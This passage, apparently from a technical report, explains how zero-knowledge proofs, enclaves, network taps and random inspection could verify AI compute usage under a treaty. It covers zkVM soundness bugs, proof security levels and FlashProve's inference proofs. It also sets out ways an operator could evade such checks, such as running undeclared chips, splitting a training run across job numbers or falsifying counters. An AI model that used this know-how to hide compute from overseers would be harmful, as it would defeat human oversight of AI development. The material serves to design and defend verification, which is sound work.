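The spot checks work only if errors survive the merging steps in FRI, where the prover combines lists using a random number r. Suppose one list is off by 3 and another is off by 2 at the same position. The merged error is 3 + 2r, which is zero modulo 97 only if r is 47. With errors in many positions, different values of r cancel different errors, and a cheating prover hopes for an r that cancels enough of them at once. A theorem called a proximity gap rules this out by showing that either every merged list is close to a polynomial or almost none is. Mathematicians had proved such gaps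 up to the Johnson bound, and many projects assumed that they held almost up to capacity.

In November 2025, six papers on proximity gaps appeared within a week, and three disproved the conjecture for some parameters, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*. One of the three, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025), refuted versions of the conjecture behind FRI and several related tests, including WHIR, which OpenVM 2.0 uses. It also showed that proving a strong enough proximity gap would settle a long-standing question about how many polynomials can lie near a damaged list, so a full answer is unlikely to be easy.

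In April, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) added a simple counterexample in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*. It applies to columns labeled with the powers of one number in a prime field, as in the four-record example and many real provers. They built a family of merged lists in which many, but not all, are close to polynomials. The closer θ is to capacity, the more of these lists can be close to polynomials.

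Other results were positive. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved proximity gaps for columns with randomly chosen labels. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proved them up to capacity for an encoding that bundles several values into one symbol. Existing provers would have to change how they encode their columns to use these results. For the usual encoding, the region between the Johnson bound and the refuted parameters remains open. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes a $1 million prize for work on the problem.

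According to zkSecurity, moving to proven parameters roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly changes proving time. Moving just outside the refuted region instead adds only 2–3% but leaves some uncertainty. A regulator that receives one file a day has no reason to accept that uncertainty to save a few hundred kilobytes.

Merging slightly complicates the operator's side, because the prover has to prove every check the verifier would have made. The earlier estimate of 580 million recursion hashes a day was for 50 checks per proof. It rises to about 1.2 billion with 100 checks and 1.5 billion with 128. At Plonky3's rate on a desktop processor, computing these hashes would take 25 minutes with 100 checks and 32 with 128, instead of 12. The cost estimate of a few dollars a day is already based on OpenVM at 100 provable bits, so the refutations don't change it.

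### The Ethereum Foundation's milestones for 2026

Kadianakis warned in December 2025 that an advertised 100 bits of security "might actually be 80". The 2–3% increase in proof size suggests that the loss so far is smaller, perhaps two or three bits, but a revised conjecture could fail too. The Foundation therefore asked zkVM teams for provable security and set three deadlines for 2026.

Teams were to enter all their circuits into soundcalc by the end of February. By the end of May, they were to outline how they merge proofs and reach 100 bits of provable security with proofs no larger than 600 KiB. The final milestone requires 128 bits, proofs no larger than 300 KiB, and a formal argument that the merging is secure. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved that deadline from the end of the year to early December and extended soundcalc to lookup arguments,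 since a system is only as secure as its weakest step.

OpenVM reached the May figures early. In April, Sun reported 100 bits of provable security and proofs under 300 kilobytes, which also meets the final size limit. But the July production release still had 100 bits, and 马铃薯 describes 128 bits as a goal for Pico Prism. leanVM, the specialized system for signatures, comes closer to 128, with about 124 proven bits.

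A developer can raise the security level without lengthening the proof by using grinding, which makes the prover solve a small puzzle before it learns the spot checks. A 20-bit puzzle makes each private forgery attempt about a million times more work, while an honest prover solves it only once per proof. Kadianakis lists grinding among the techniques that make the final milestone achievable.

### Bugs that security bits don't count

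Security levels describe the mathematical design and assume that the code implements it correctly. RISC Zero 2.0.0 had a bug in its memory check that let a dishonest prover choose what a memory read returned. A log program could have read a counter as 1 when the record contained 5, and the verifier would have accepted the lower total. Version 3.0.5 fixed the bug.

Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026) reproduced the bug by fault injection in *Introducing zkvmBlast*. Their tool changes one value, such as the result of an addition or a memory read, during an otherwise honest run and passes the resulting proof to an unmodified verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof even though the program's output has changed, the constraints are incomplete. An operator could test its log program the same way by altering a counter.

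An AI auditor, zkao, found the forgery bug in OpenVM's pairing library (CVE-2026-46669). Chaliasos and Pham had run zkao with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and again with those models' successors. It produced a small working example of the attack. People then confirmed the bug and reported it to the OpenVM team, which fixed it in version 1.6.0. A log program that checks only P-256 signatures would not have used that library, but one that checks BLS signatures might have.

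A lookup argument can also accept a false claim that is repeated enough times. In the XOR example modulo 97, the false claim that 1 ⊕ 1 = 1 added the term 1/6 and made the two sides differ. If the operator made that claim 97 times, the extra terms would add up to 97/6, which is zero modulo 97, so the two sides would match again. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) explains that the total number of such terms must therefore stay below the size of the field, about two billion for a 31-bit field. An auditor of a custom log circuit has to check for a similar limit.

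Chaliasos and colleagues also ran the same programs on several zkVMs and on a reference simulator, then investigated every disagreement. By August 2026 they had found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. None let a false statement pass verification. In four cases, the zkVM departed from the RISC-V specification while running a program, but the result then failed at the proving or verification step. The other three bugs made valid programs impossible to prove. One involved register x0, which must always contain zero. When a program added 7 and 3 and wrote the result to x0, the zkVM should have discarded the 10. SP1 and Pico instead required x0 to hold both 10 and 0, so no proof was possible.

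For a usage log, such a bug could make an honest operator miss its deadline or give a dishonest one an excuse for missing it. Running the log program without generating a proof would not reveal the bug. In one of the OpenVM cases, the prover reported success, but the verifier then rejected the proof. Tests before launch should therefore include generating and verifying real proofs.

More findings are likely. *Update on Project 7* (Gunton, 2026) mentions many bugs and departures from the RISC-V specification across three zkVMs, some not yet public.

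### Machine-checked proofs and their gaps

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs. Engineers state precisely what the code should do and prove mathematically that it does, and a program such as Lean checks every step of the proof. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified SP1's constraints for 62 RISC-V instructions.

Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found that 51 of the 62 had complete and correct proofs:

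| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Memory loads and stores | 11 | 4 |

The missing arithmetic proof was for one comparison instruction. Its theorem assumed that the same column contained both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a proof of the theorem even if the circuit had been wrong. The circuit turned out to be correct. None of the seven load instructions had a finished proof, and the theorems for four-byte loads described one-byte loads instead. A log program uses a four-byte load for nearly every counter it reads.

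The verification also assumed that memory reads return the right values and that SP1's tables agree with each other, so it would not have caught a bug like the one in RISC Zero's memory check. It did not cover whether SP1 can prove every valid program. Gunton ran the official RISC-V tests and found a jump instruction whose correct execution SP1 could not prove. Succinct fixed this in version 6.1.0.

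A reviewer found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong load sizes by having a language model list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. The proofs are also getting faster to write. Veridise reports that verifying a zkVM's RISC-V circuits used to take months or several hundred thousand dollars, and now takes one expert about ten weeks. Precompiles add work, since a zkVM may have 60 to 100 of them. OpenVM's 2026 audit came with proofs for its new SHA-2 and Keccak circuits, and the SHA-2 proofs are useful for a log that uses SHA-256.

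leanVM has gone furthest. In November 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that its formal verification was complete from end to end, according to 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026). The Foundation is also running a three-year, $20 million verification program for larger zkVMs. A verified zkVM would still prove whatever program it receives, so someone has to check separately that the log program applies the agreed rules.

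### Proofs that are short but reveal data

Without masking, each spot check gives the verifier one value of a column's polynomial, as in the four-record example. With 100 spot checks, a verifier that knows all but 100 entries of a column can recover the rest. A regulator might know that most chips in a batch were idle, so it could realistically learn about the others this way.

SP1 and similar systems are not zero-knowledge by themselves, as Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. After merging, the verifier sees openings from the last merging circuit instead of the log's own columns. This makes the data harder to extract but doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden. The operator needs that guarantee because it can't take back a leaked log. A soundness bug is easier to recover from, since the operator can fix the software and prove the same records again.

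Succinct addresses this with VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to hash-based systems like SP1's and slows the prover by only about 3%. VEIL uses random values to mask what the verifier sees when the prover opens its hashed commitments, and it puts the short algebraic messages inside a small zero-knowledge proof. In the earlier sum-check example, the verifier learned from the message 8 − 2x that the first two counters add up to 8. With VEIL, the verifier would learn only that the hidden message passes the check.

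OpenVM 2.0 uses the same general type of commitment, so the method may work there too. If the overhead were also 3%, hiding the reference fleet's log would take about four more minutes of GPU time a day, which would cost about ten cents.

VEIL's security rests on about thirty pages of mathematics. Dalal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write Lean proofs of the main theorems, largely without help. People spent about one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper, but formal proofs often take ten times as long. The paper had claimed that one protocol hides the data perfectly from a verifier that follows the rules, but the Lean work showed that it does so only almost perfectly. The difference doesn't matter for practical versions that use the Fiat–Shamir transform.

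Most of the human effort went into the definitions, which Lean can't check against what people meant. Claude sometimes defined dishonest provers as having less information than real ones would, or changed the order of "for every" and "there exists" in a claim about zero knowledge. That order matters because "every verifier has a simulator" is a weaker guarantee than "one simulator works for every verifier". The proofs cover the theorems but not the software implementation.

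The older solution is to wrap the proof in an elliptic-curve proof, as OpenVM does with Halo2. zkSecurity reviewed OpenVM's wrapper as a way to compress proofs, but compressing a proof does not automatically hide its input.

### Hash functions, quantum computers and new attacks

In November 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers compared five hash functions for the network's move to hash-based cryptography and recommended Keccak-256 over Poseidon2. They wanted the function with the most public cryptanalysis and a wide safety margin, according to Danga's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026). They rejected BLAKE3, which is faster to prove, because it has been analyzed less and has only seven rounds.

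The choice was possible because conventional hashes no longer take so much longer to prove than hashes designed for proof systems. leanVM proves more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware. At that rate, proving the fleet's 288 million daily hashes would take less than ten minutes. The same reasoning favors SHA-256 for chips.

Even if the chips keep using SHA-256, the proofs may still depend on Poseidon2, because many zkVMs use it for their own Merkle trees. An attack on Poseidon2 might then let an operator forge proofs until the zkVM's developers replaced it. An attack on the chips' hash would be worse, because the operator might be able to change old records without changing the root that the verifier holds. The chips' hash is also the hardest to replace, so it makes sense to be most conservative in choosing it.

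Quantum computers threaten the chips' signatures before they threaten hash-based proofs. 品傳媒 cites a March 2026 estimate by Google Quantum AI that about 1,200 error-corrected qubits might be enough to break 256-bit elliptic curves. No existing quantum computer can do this. The US standards agency NIST recommends phasing out ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, by 2030 and banning it by 2035, which is within the working life of a long treaty. An elliptic-curve wrapper around a hash-based proof has the same weakness.

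Attacks by ordinary computers may be the more urgent problem for some systems. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash is vulnerable to attacks by today's computers (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds but said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash uses Groth16 proofs on an elliptic curve called BN254, along with other specialized cryptography. Many zkVM wrappers made for Ethereum also use BN254, so a chip operator should avoid them until it has confirmed that the warning doesn't apply to them.

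On December 3, Baird (2026) reported in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* that security agencies were warning of new cryptographic breakthroughs. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* about weaknesses found with AI. The companies say that these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that they have restricted access to the findings. The Foundation's warning came at around the same time, but the timing alone doesn't connect it to the findings. The statement gives a chip operator no basis for abandoning a particular hash or proof system, or for assuming that its own is unaffected, so the practical response is to make every algorithm replaceable.

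### A checklist for the regulator

1. Set the parameters in the agreement. Require at least 100 provable bits now and 128 by a fixed date, with a soundcalc report that covers lookups and merging in the exact version used. Require zero knowledge as a separate property. The regulator should also generate the verification key from the source code itself, because zkSecurity's audit assumes that someone did this honestly.

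2. Pay for audits of the whole system, including the log program, the precompiles and the code that hides the data. The four phases of the OpenVM 2.0 audit took about 20 consultant-weeks, and one of them reviewed only changes between two versions. The agreement needs time and money for such reviews after every update. It should also require fault tests in which the verifier must reject a changed counter, a missing record and an invalid signature.

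3. Ask for a second proof from an independently written zkVM, about the same root and the same total. Hagopian describes a similar plan for Ethereum, so that a bug in one system does no harm. For the reference fleet this would probably add a few GPU-hours a day. Two zkVMs running the same log program would repeat any mistake in its rules, however, so at least the most important rules deserve two separate implementations. The agreement should also say how long one proof is enough if the other prover fails.

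4. Make the operator retain the records, random padding and signatures for several years, so that it can prove any period again.

5. Agree in advance on what happens after a bug. The operator should install the fixed version and prove the affected period again, against the roots that the regulator already holds. At the baseline estimate, a full year would take about 840 GPU-hours, or four and a half days on eight RTX 5090s. An operator that had used the bug to prove a false total would be unable to produce the new proof. A forgery would then succeed only if the bug stayed hidden until the operator was allowed to delete its records.

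## Comparing costs with proving the computation and with trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof over usage logs adds about one millionth to the GPU time that the reference fleet already uses. Proving the training computation itself takes far more, and governance researchers have generally judged zero-knowledge proofs too expensive for checking large training runs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of proving the computation at about 500,000 times the training itself. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove.

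The difference comes from how many constraints each proof needs. At 25% of full speed, an H100 does about 15 quadrillion operations a minute, made up of 7.5 quadrillion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 constraints for each such pair, so proving the whole minute would take nearly 700 quadrillion constraints, compared with about 27,000 for that minute's usage record.

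The more expensive proofs do show more, such as which model the chips ran, and they have become much cheaper since Baker's estimate.

### Proving a model's replies

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a reply. The provider first commits to the model's weights. It answers each request as usual, then recomputes the reply on separate hardware and proves that the computation used the committed weights. The proof hides the weights and the intermediate values, but not the model's architecture.

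The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). One H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. That rate counts every token in the request, including the prompt. As 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains, each request in the main test had 1,024 tokens, and its proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. A batch of 24 requests took 223 seconds:

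24 × 1,024 / 223 = 110 tokens a second

The same batch contained only 24 checked output tokens, or one every nine seconds. In another test, the proofs checked every token of the reply and did not take measurably longer. The rate in that test was 39 reply tokens a second, which is the better figure for an operator that wants to prove whole replies.

Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The comparison is with processing a prompt, when the model handles many tokens at once. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead for ordinary chatbot use should be lower.

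At the measured overhead, an operator that used the whole reference fleet to serve replies would need 7 to 9 million more GPUs to prove them all. To keep the overhead below 1%, it could prove about one reply in 10,000, with the verifier choosing which ones at random.

Progress has been fast. Before FlashProve, proving 1,000 tokens with this model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That test ran on a small desktop system, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes, compared with 19 megabytes for FlashProve. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

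FlashProve is still limited to requests of 1,024 tokens. Its developers proved the protocol's security in Lean but, according to Pogorelec, don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) says FlashProve could be used to confirm that hardware serves inference. This could support a rule that certain chips may only answer requests, not train new models. However, proofs of inference can't rule out training at other times or on other chips in the same fleet.

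A log proof could help close this gap by supplying the total amount of computation. The operator would commit to the full list of requests and prove a random sample of them with FlashProve. Llama 4 Maverick does about 35 trillion operations for a 1,024-token request, so a regulator can work out how much computation the listed requests should have taken. If the log showed 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a day and the requests on the list accounted for only half of them, the operator would have to explain the rest.

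### Proving sampled steps of a training run

Training is harder to prove than inference because it also includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the cost mainly by proving a small sample of the computation. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
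2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step and link them into a hash chain. Network taps separately hash the data that servers send each other.
3. The auditor picks a step. The developer reloads the weights from that point, repeats the step on ordinary GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM.
4. The auditor picks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix multiplication. The zkVM recomputes those entries and checks their inputs against the committed roots.

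For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, one of the multiplications in each layer needs 16,384 products per entry. Adding the two matching multiplications in the backward pass gives 34,816 products per sample, so this part of the proof takes

4,605 × 34,816 × 90 = 14 billion constraints

The other operations raise the total to 210 billion per layer, or 26 trillion for all 126 layers. Proving every entry of that one forward multiplication would take about 50 trillion, nearly twice as many as the sampled proof of the whole step.

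At the assumed rate of a million constraints a second per GPU, proving a step takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000. A step costs $1,000 on average in a $100 million training run with 100,000 steps, so even a sampled proof costs fourteen times as much as the step. The method is affordable because the developer proves very few steps. The paper's suggested plan of ten full-step proofs and 10,600 smaller checks costs about $326,000.

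The advertised overhead of 2–10% comes from changes to training. Most of it is due to making the computation exactly repeatable. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the result of a floating-point sum depend on that order, so a repeated step might not match the committed results. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

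Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a 1.6–8.2% slowdown from fixing the order, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5–1.5%. The measurement doesn't cover runs that split individual layers across several GPUs, as many large runs do. For those runs, the available repeatable settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The team proposes custom software to fix this but has not yet built it.

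The design can also enforce a compute limit, using a running counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

This has the same form as the hourly running total for a usage log, except that the amount added at each step follows from the committed description of the model, so the proof doesn't depend on the chip's own counter. But the developer proves only some of the steps, so the auditor relies on the hash chain and the network taps to count the others.

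A developer could still try to train on more data than it declared. If it used twice as much, half of its steps would use data outside the committed dataset. An auditor that checked the inputs of seven random steps would catch it with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or just over 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a compute limit would cost $15,000–25,000 for the whole run. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $100 million run uses 50 million GPU-hours, and a proof over its usage log would cost about $70 at the baseline rate.

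These figures are still mostly estimates. The team expects a deployable proof of concept in about three years, but nobody has yet proved a backward pass in a GPU's native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. If that proved impossible, the protocol would need a redesign. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

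### What a log total leaves out

A log proof takes little computation because it doesn't check whether the chips' counters are correct. If the operator of the reference fleet kept another 5,000 H100s off the roster and ran them at 25% of full speed, they would do 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 94 days. Every daily proof for the registered fleet would still verify. Counters that missed 5% of the registered chips' work would leave the same amount of work unreported.

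The fleet's total also can't show whether any single model crossed the threshold, because the registered fleet does 10²⁵ operations in less than five days. Checking a single model requires records with job numbers, which would normally come from the operator's scheduling software. An operator could split one training run between two job numbers, and a proof over the log would add them up separately.

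In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers total training compute too coarse a measure to prevent secret AI development. The paper, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, discusses rules such as allowing only approved models or banning certain uses. Checking those rules requires evidence about individual workloads, which counters don't contain. Counters are enough to check a limit on a fleet's total computation, however, if they are accurate and the roster is complete.

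### Evidence from outside the chips

Cankaya proposes network taps as a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI chips, as do Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter copies the light in a fiber cable, and a simple device hashes the copied traffic. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the device isn't leaking anything else, and stores the traffic in case the verifier later asks to check a random part.

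A tap could expose some false counters. In a large training run, servers exchange data at every step, so a tap between them would show activity even if their chips' counters showed them as idle. The log program could read signed traffic counts from the taps as additional records and reject a log that conflicts with them.

But taps between the servers have to handle far more data than taps on a cluster's outside connection, where Cankaya would put them by default. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list building an open-hardware tap that can hash 400 gigabits a second as an unsolved engineering problem. In the meantime, they suggest network cards with signed firmware, which can run in existing clusters but protect less well against a compromised supplier. Neither kind of tap captures traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

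Memory tests could check chips that the log lists as idle. The verifier fills a chip's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces, which must be returned within a short deadline. A chip that is secretly holding a model has no room for all the data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can reliably distinguish local reads from remote fetches. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would also take tens of minutes.

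None of these methods would find chips in an undeclared building. For that, the verifier needs other evidence, such as chip sales records.

### Enclaves and random inspection

An operator could also have a secure enclave add up the log. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of which program it ran. The enclave would read the log in plain form, check the chips' signatures, and release only a signed statement that the total is below the limit. An ordinary processor core could process a day of the reference fleet's records in a few minutes, so the computing would cost almost nothing.

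The verifier then has to trust the enclave's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted its signing key. Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept this, since each would suspect the other's chipmakers of cooperating with their government. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

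This objection also applies to a log proof, because the verifier must trust the chips to count and sign. If the same company makes the counters and the enclave, a log proof only partly removes the need to trust that company. It still protects against attacks on the enclave, and since it costs only a few dollars a day, the verifier has little reason to accept that additional risk.

Random inspection needs neither a proof nor an enclave. The operator commits to the log, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator reveals them with the chips' signatures. If the records' standard deviation is about the same as their mean, a sample of n records gives an estimate of the total with a typical relative error of about 1/√n. A sample of 4,605 records would give a 95% margin of error of about 3%, which is enough if the total is far below the operator's limit. If the total is within 0.1% of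 the limit, the verifier would have to see about four million records, and the operator might prefer to prove the total.

| Method | Computing cost per day | What the verifier must trust | What it learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log proof | A few dollars | Chip counters and signatures, the proof system | Only that the total is below the limit | Fast provers exist, but no complete system for logs |
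| Enclave | Almost nothing | Chip counters and signatures, the enclave's maker | Only that the total is below the limit | Enclaves are on sale |
| Random inspection | Almost nothing | Chip counters and signatures | The sampled records and an estimate of the total | Needs no new computing technology |

All three also need signed usage records and a complete roster. Random inspection is the least technically demanding, but each inspection reveals real records, and over several years a verifier could learn a lot about how the operator runs its fleet.

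### The case for keeping proofs as a later option

Cankaya calls zero-knowledge proofs the "tentative plan B". Under plan A, the operator brings randomly selected records into an isolated room with at least three groups of computers. The operator trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each group repeats the recorded computation, and a result leaves the room only if all the groups produce the same one.

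Cankaya prefers this plan mainly because it could be ready sooner. Verification should work with existing chips, cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to deploy. It should also allow inspectors to apply new tests to old evidence, including tests that use AI to judge what a model was doing. Both plans use the same taps and commitments, so treaty partners could switch to proofs later without replacing them.

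However, plan A would be very hard in practice because repeating a computation exactly requires every part of the software to be deterministic, including the math libraries, the communication between chips and each company's own GPU code. A software update could break determinism without anyone noticing, and some of the code belongs to vendors that the operator can't force to change it. The slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured is modest, but keeping a whole fleet's software repeatable for years would be much harder than doing so for one test. Their training proofs also require deterministic software, so choosing plan B wouldn't avoid the problem for training.

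FlashProve avoids this problem for inference by using an integer version of the model, since integer sums come out the same in any order. The provider must then make sure that the model serving users gives the same answers as the integer version. FlashProve also weakens an older objection to plan B, that proving every token in a long context would be far too slow. One proof covers all 1,024 tokens of a request, though AI agents often work with much longer contexts.

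For usage logs, these arguments favor proofs over the isolated room. The counters are integers, so repeatability is not a problem, and the reference fleet's proofs would need only one server, far below Cankaya's 1% target. An isolated room would need three separate groups of computers and constant physical security to check the same sum. It would be more useful for questions that can't be answered from a log, such as what a particular model was doing.
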